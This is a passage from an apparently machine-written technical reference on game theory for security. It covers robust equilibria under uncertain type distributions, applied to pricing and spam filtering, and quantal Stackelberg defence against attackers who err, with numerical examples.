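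A provider that averages only the worst 20% of its beliefs about the mix gives the two mixes equal weight, so it picks the moderate filter (4.15 against 4.38). If further evidence reduces the probability of the second mix to 1%, it goes back to the plain filter (2.28 against 2.67).

The two versions usually differ even when players minimise expected loss, because only the predictive version treats a player's own type as evidence about ζ. This difference disappears for a defender with no private type, because it has no such evidence (derived for this reference).

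Tao and Xu prove that both equilibria approach the one the players would reach if they knew the true distribution. Under typical conditions, the distance between the strategies after t rounds is, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/√t. The caution about ζ therefore disappears in the long run, but any caution about the current round's types remains. Greater caution weakens the bound. If a player averages over only the worst 5% of its beliefs about ζ, the constant is at least 20 times as large as if it averages over all of them.

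Tao and Xu apply the model to firms that set prices without knowing each other's current costs. A firm loses sales when it raises its own price and gains sales when rivals raise theirs. If the firms minimise expected loss, the equilibrium is unique when, for each firm, the combined effect of rivals' prices divided by twice the effect of its own price is below 1. This ratio is 0.5 when the two effects are equal in size. Risk aversion about rivals' costs increases the ratio, so sufficiently cautious firms may no longer satisfy the condition. They might still have a unique equilibrium, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

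The model fits price competition better than it fits most attacks. Firms' past costs may become public through their accounts, but defenders rarely learn every attacker's type. The model assumes that players care only about the current round, so none of them hides its type. It doesn't require a common prior, but each player must know the others' beliefs and attitudes to risk, so a spammer would have to know the email provider's p̂. The theorems also require losses that curve smoothly as a continuous choice varies, so they don't cover a choice among a few ready-made classifiers.

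### Attackers who make mistakes

The quantal Stackelberg strategy addresses a different error. The defender assumes it knows the attacker's payoffs but allows for the attacker sometimes choosing a worse action. In the version tested by Rahman and colleagues, the probability that the attacker chooses target j is proportional to e^(λUⱼ), where Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from that target. If there are two targets and one has an expected payoff 1 higher than the other, the attacker picks it 62% of the time at λ = 0.5, 88% at λ = 2 and 99% at λ = 5 (calculated for this reference). The defender commits to the strategy with the highest expected payoff against this attacker.

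These probabilities change smoothly with the defender's strategy, so the defender's payoff has no sudden jumps. A best strategy then exists without any assumption about how the attacker breaks ties. Under standard conditions, the defender's best payoff approaches the ordinary Stackelberg value as λ grows.

A defender who assumes a perfectly rational attacker is not necessarily preparing for the worst case. In a network of eight machines, the defender's best payoff was −48.94 against a perfect best response, but it was lower at λ = 0.5 (−51.19) and λ = 2 (−49.88). At λ = 0.1 it was higher (−47.34).

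The earlier comparisons, in which the quantal strategy always beat the standard one, used attackers who followed this same formula with a different λ. Rahman and colleagues also tested the strategy for λ = 2 against 18 attackers, many of whom chose targets in other ways. It did better than the standard strategy against twelve, about the same against two and worse against four.

- The largest gain was 1.08 points, against an attacker who treats all nearly best targets as equally good and picks the one that hurts the defender most.
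- Against attackers whose errors followed a bell curve instead of the assumed formula, it also did better every time. At one typical setting, the gain was 0.19 points.
- The losses were 0.12 to 0.24 points. Three were against attackers who choose the best target most of the time and otherwise pick at random. The fourth was against one who best-responds to an imagined defender that places its decoys at random.

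Most of these differences are tiny compared with payoffs of about −78. The pattern of gains and losses was the same in eight other versions of the game. When catching an attacker was worth twice as much, the gain against the attacker who breaks near-ties against the defender reached 2.9 points.

The spam game from the beginning shows where the protection comes from (figures calculated for this reference). Suppose altering messages lowers the spammer's payoff by 2. The standard strategy uses the hardened filter 75% of the time, and its loss is 2.5 if a spammer who is indifferent between altering messages and leaving them alone leaves them alone. A spammer with λ = 5 would alter half of them, which raises the loss to 3.5.

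The best strategy against that spammer uses the hardened filter about 88% of the time, and the provider loses 2.86. Against a spammer that never makes mistakes, the provider loses 2.76 with the same strategy, 0.26 more than the ideal 2.5. The strategy also deters a perfectly rational spammer whose cost of altering messages is as low as 1.48.

The earlier mixture, which uses the hardened filter 80% of the time, gives the same kind of protection. The quantal model adds a way to decide how far above 75% to set that frequency.
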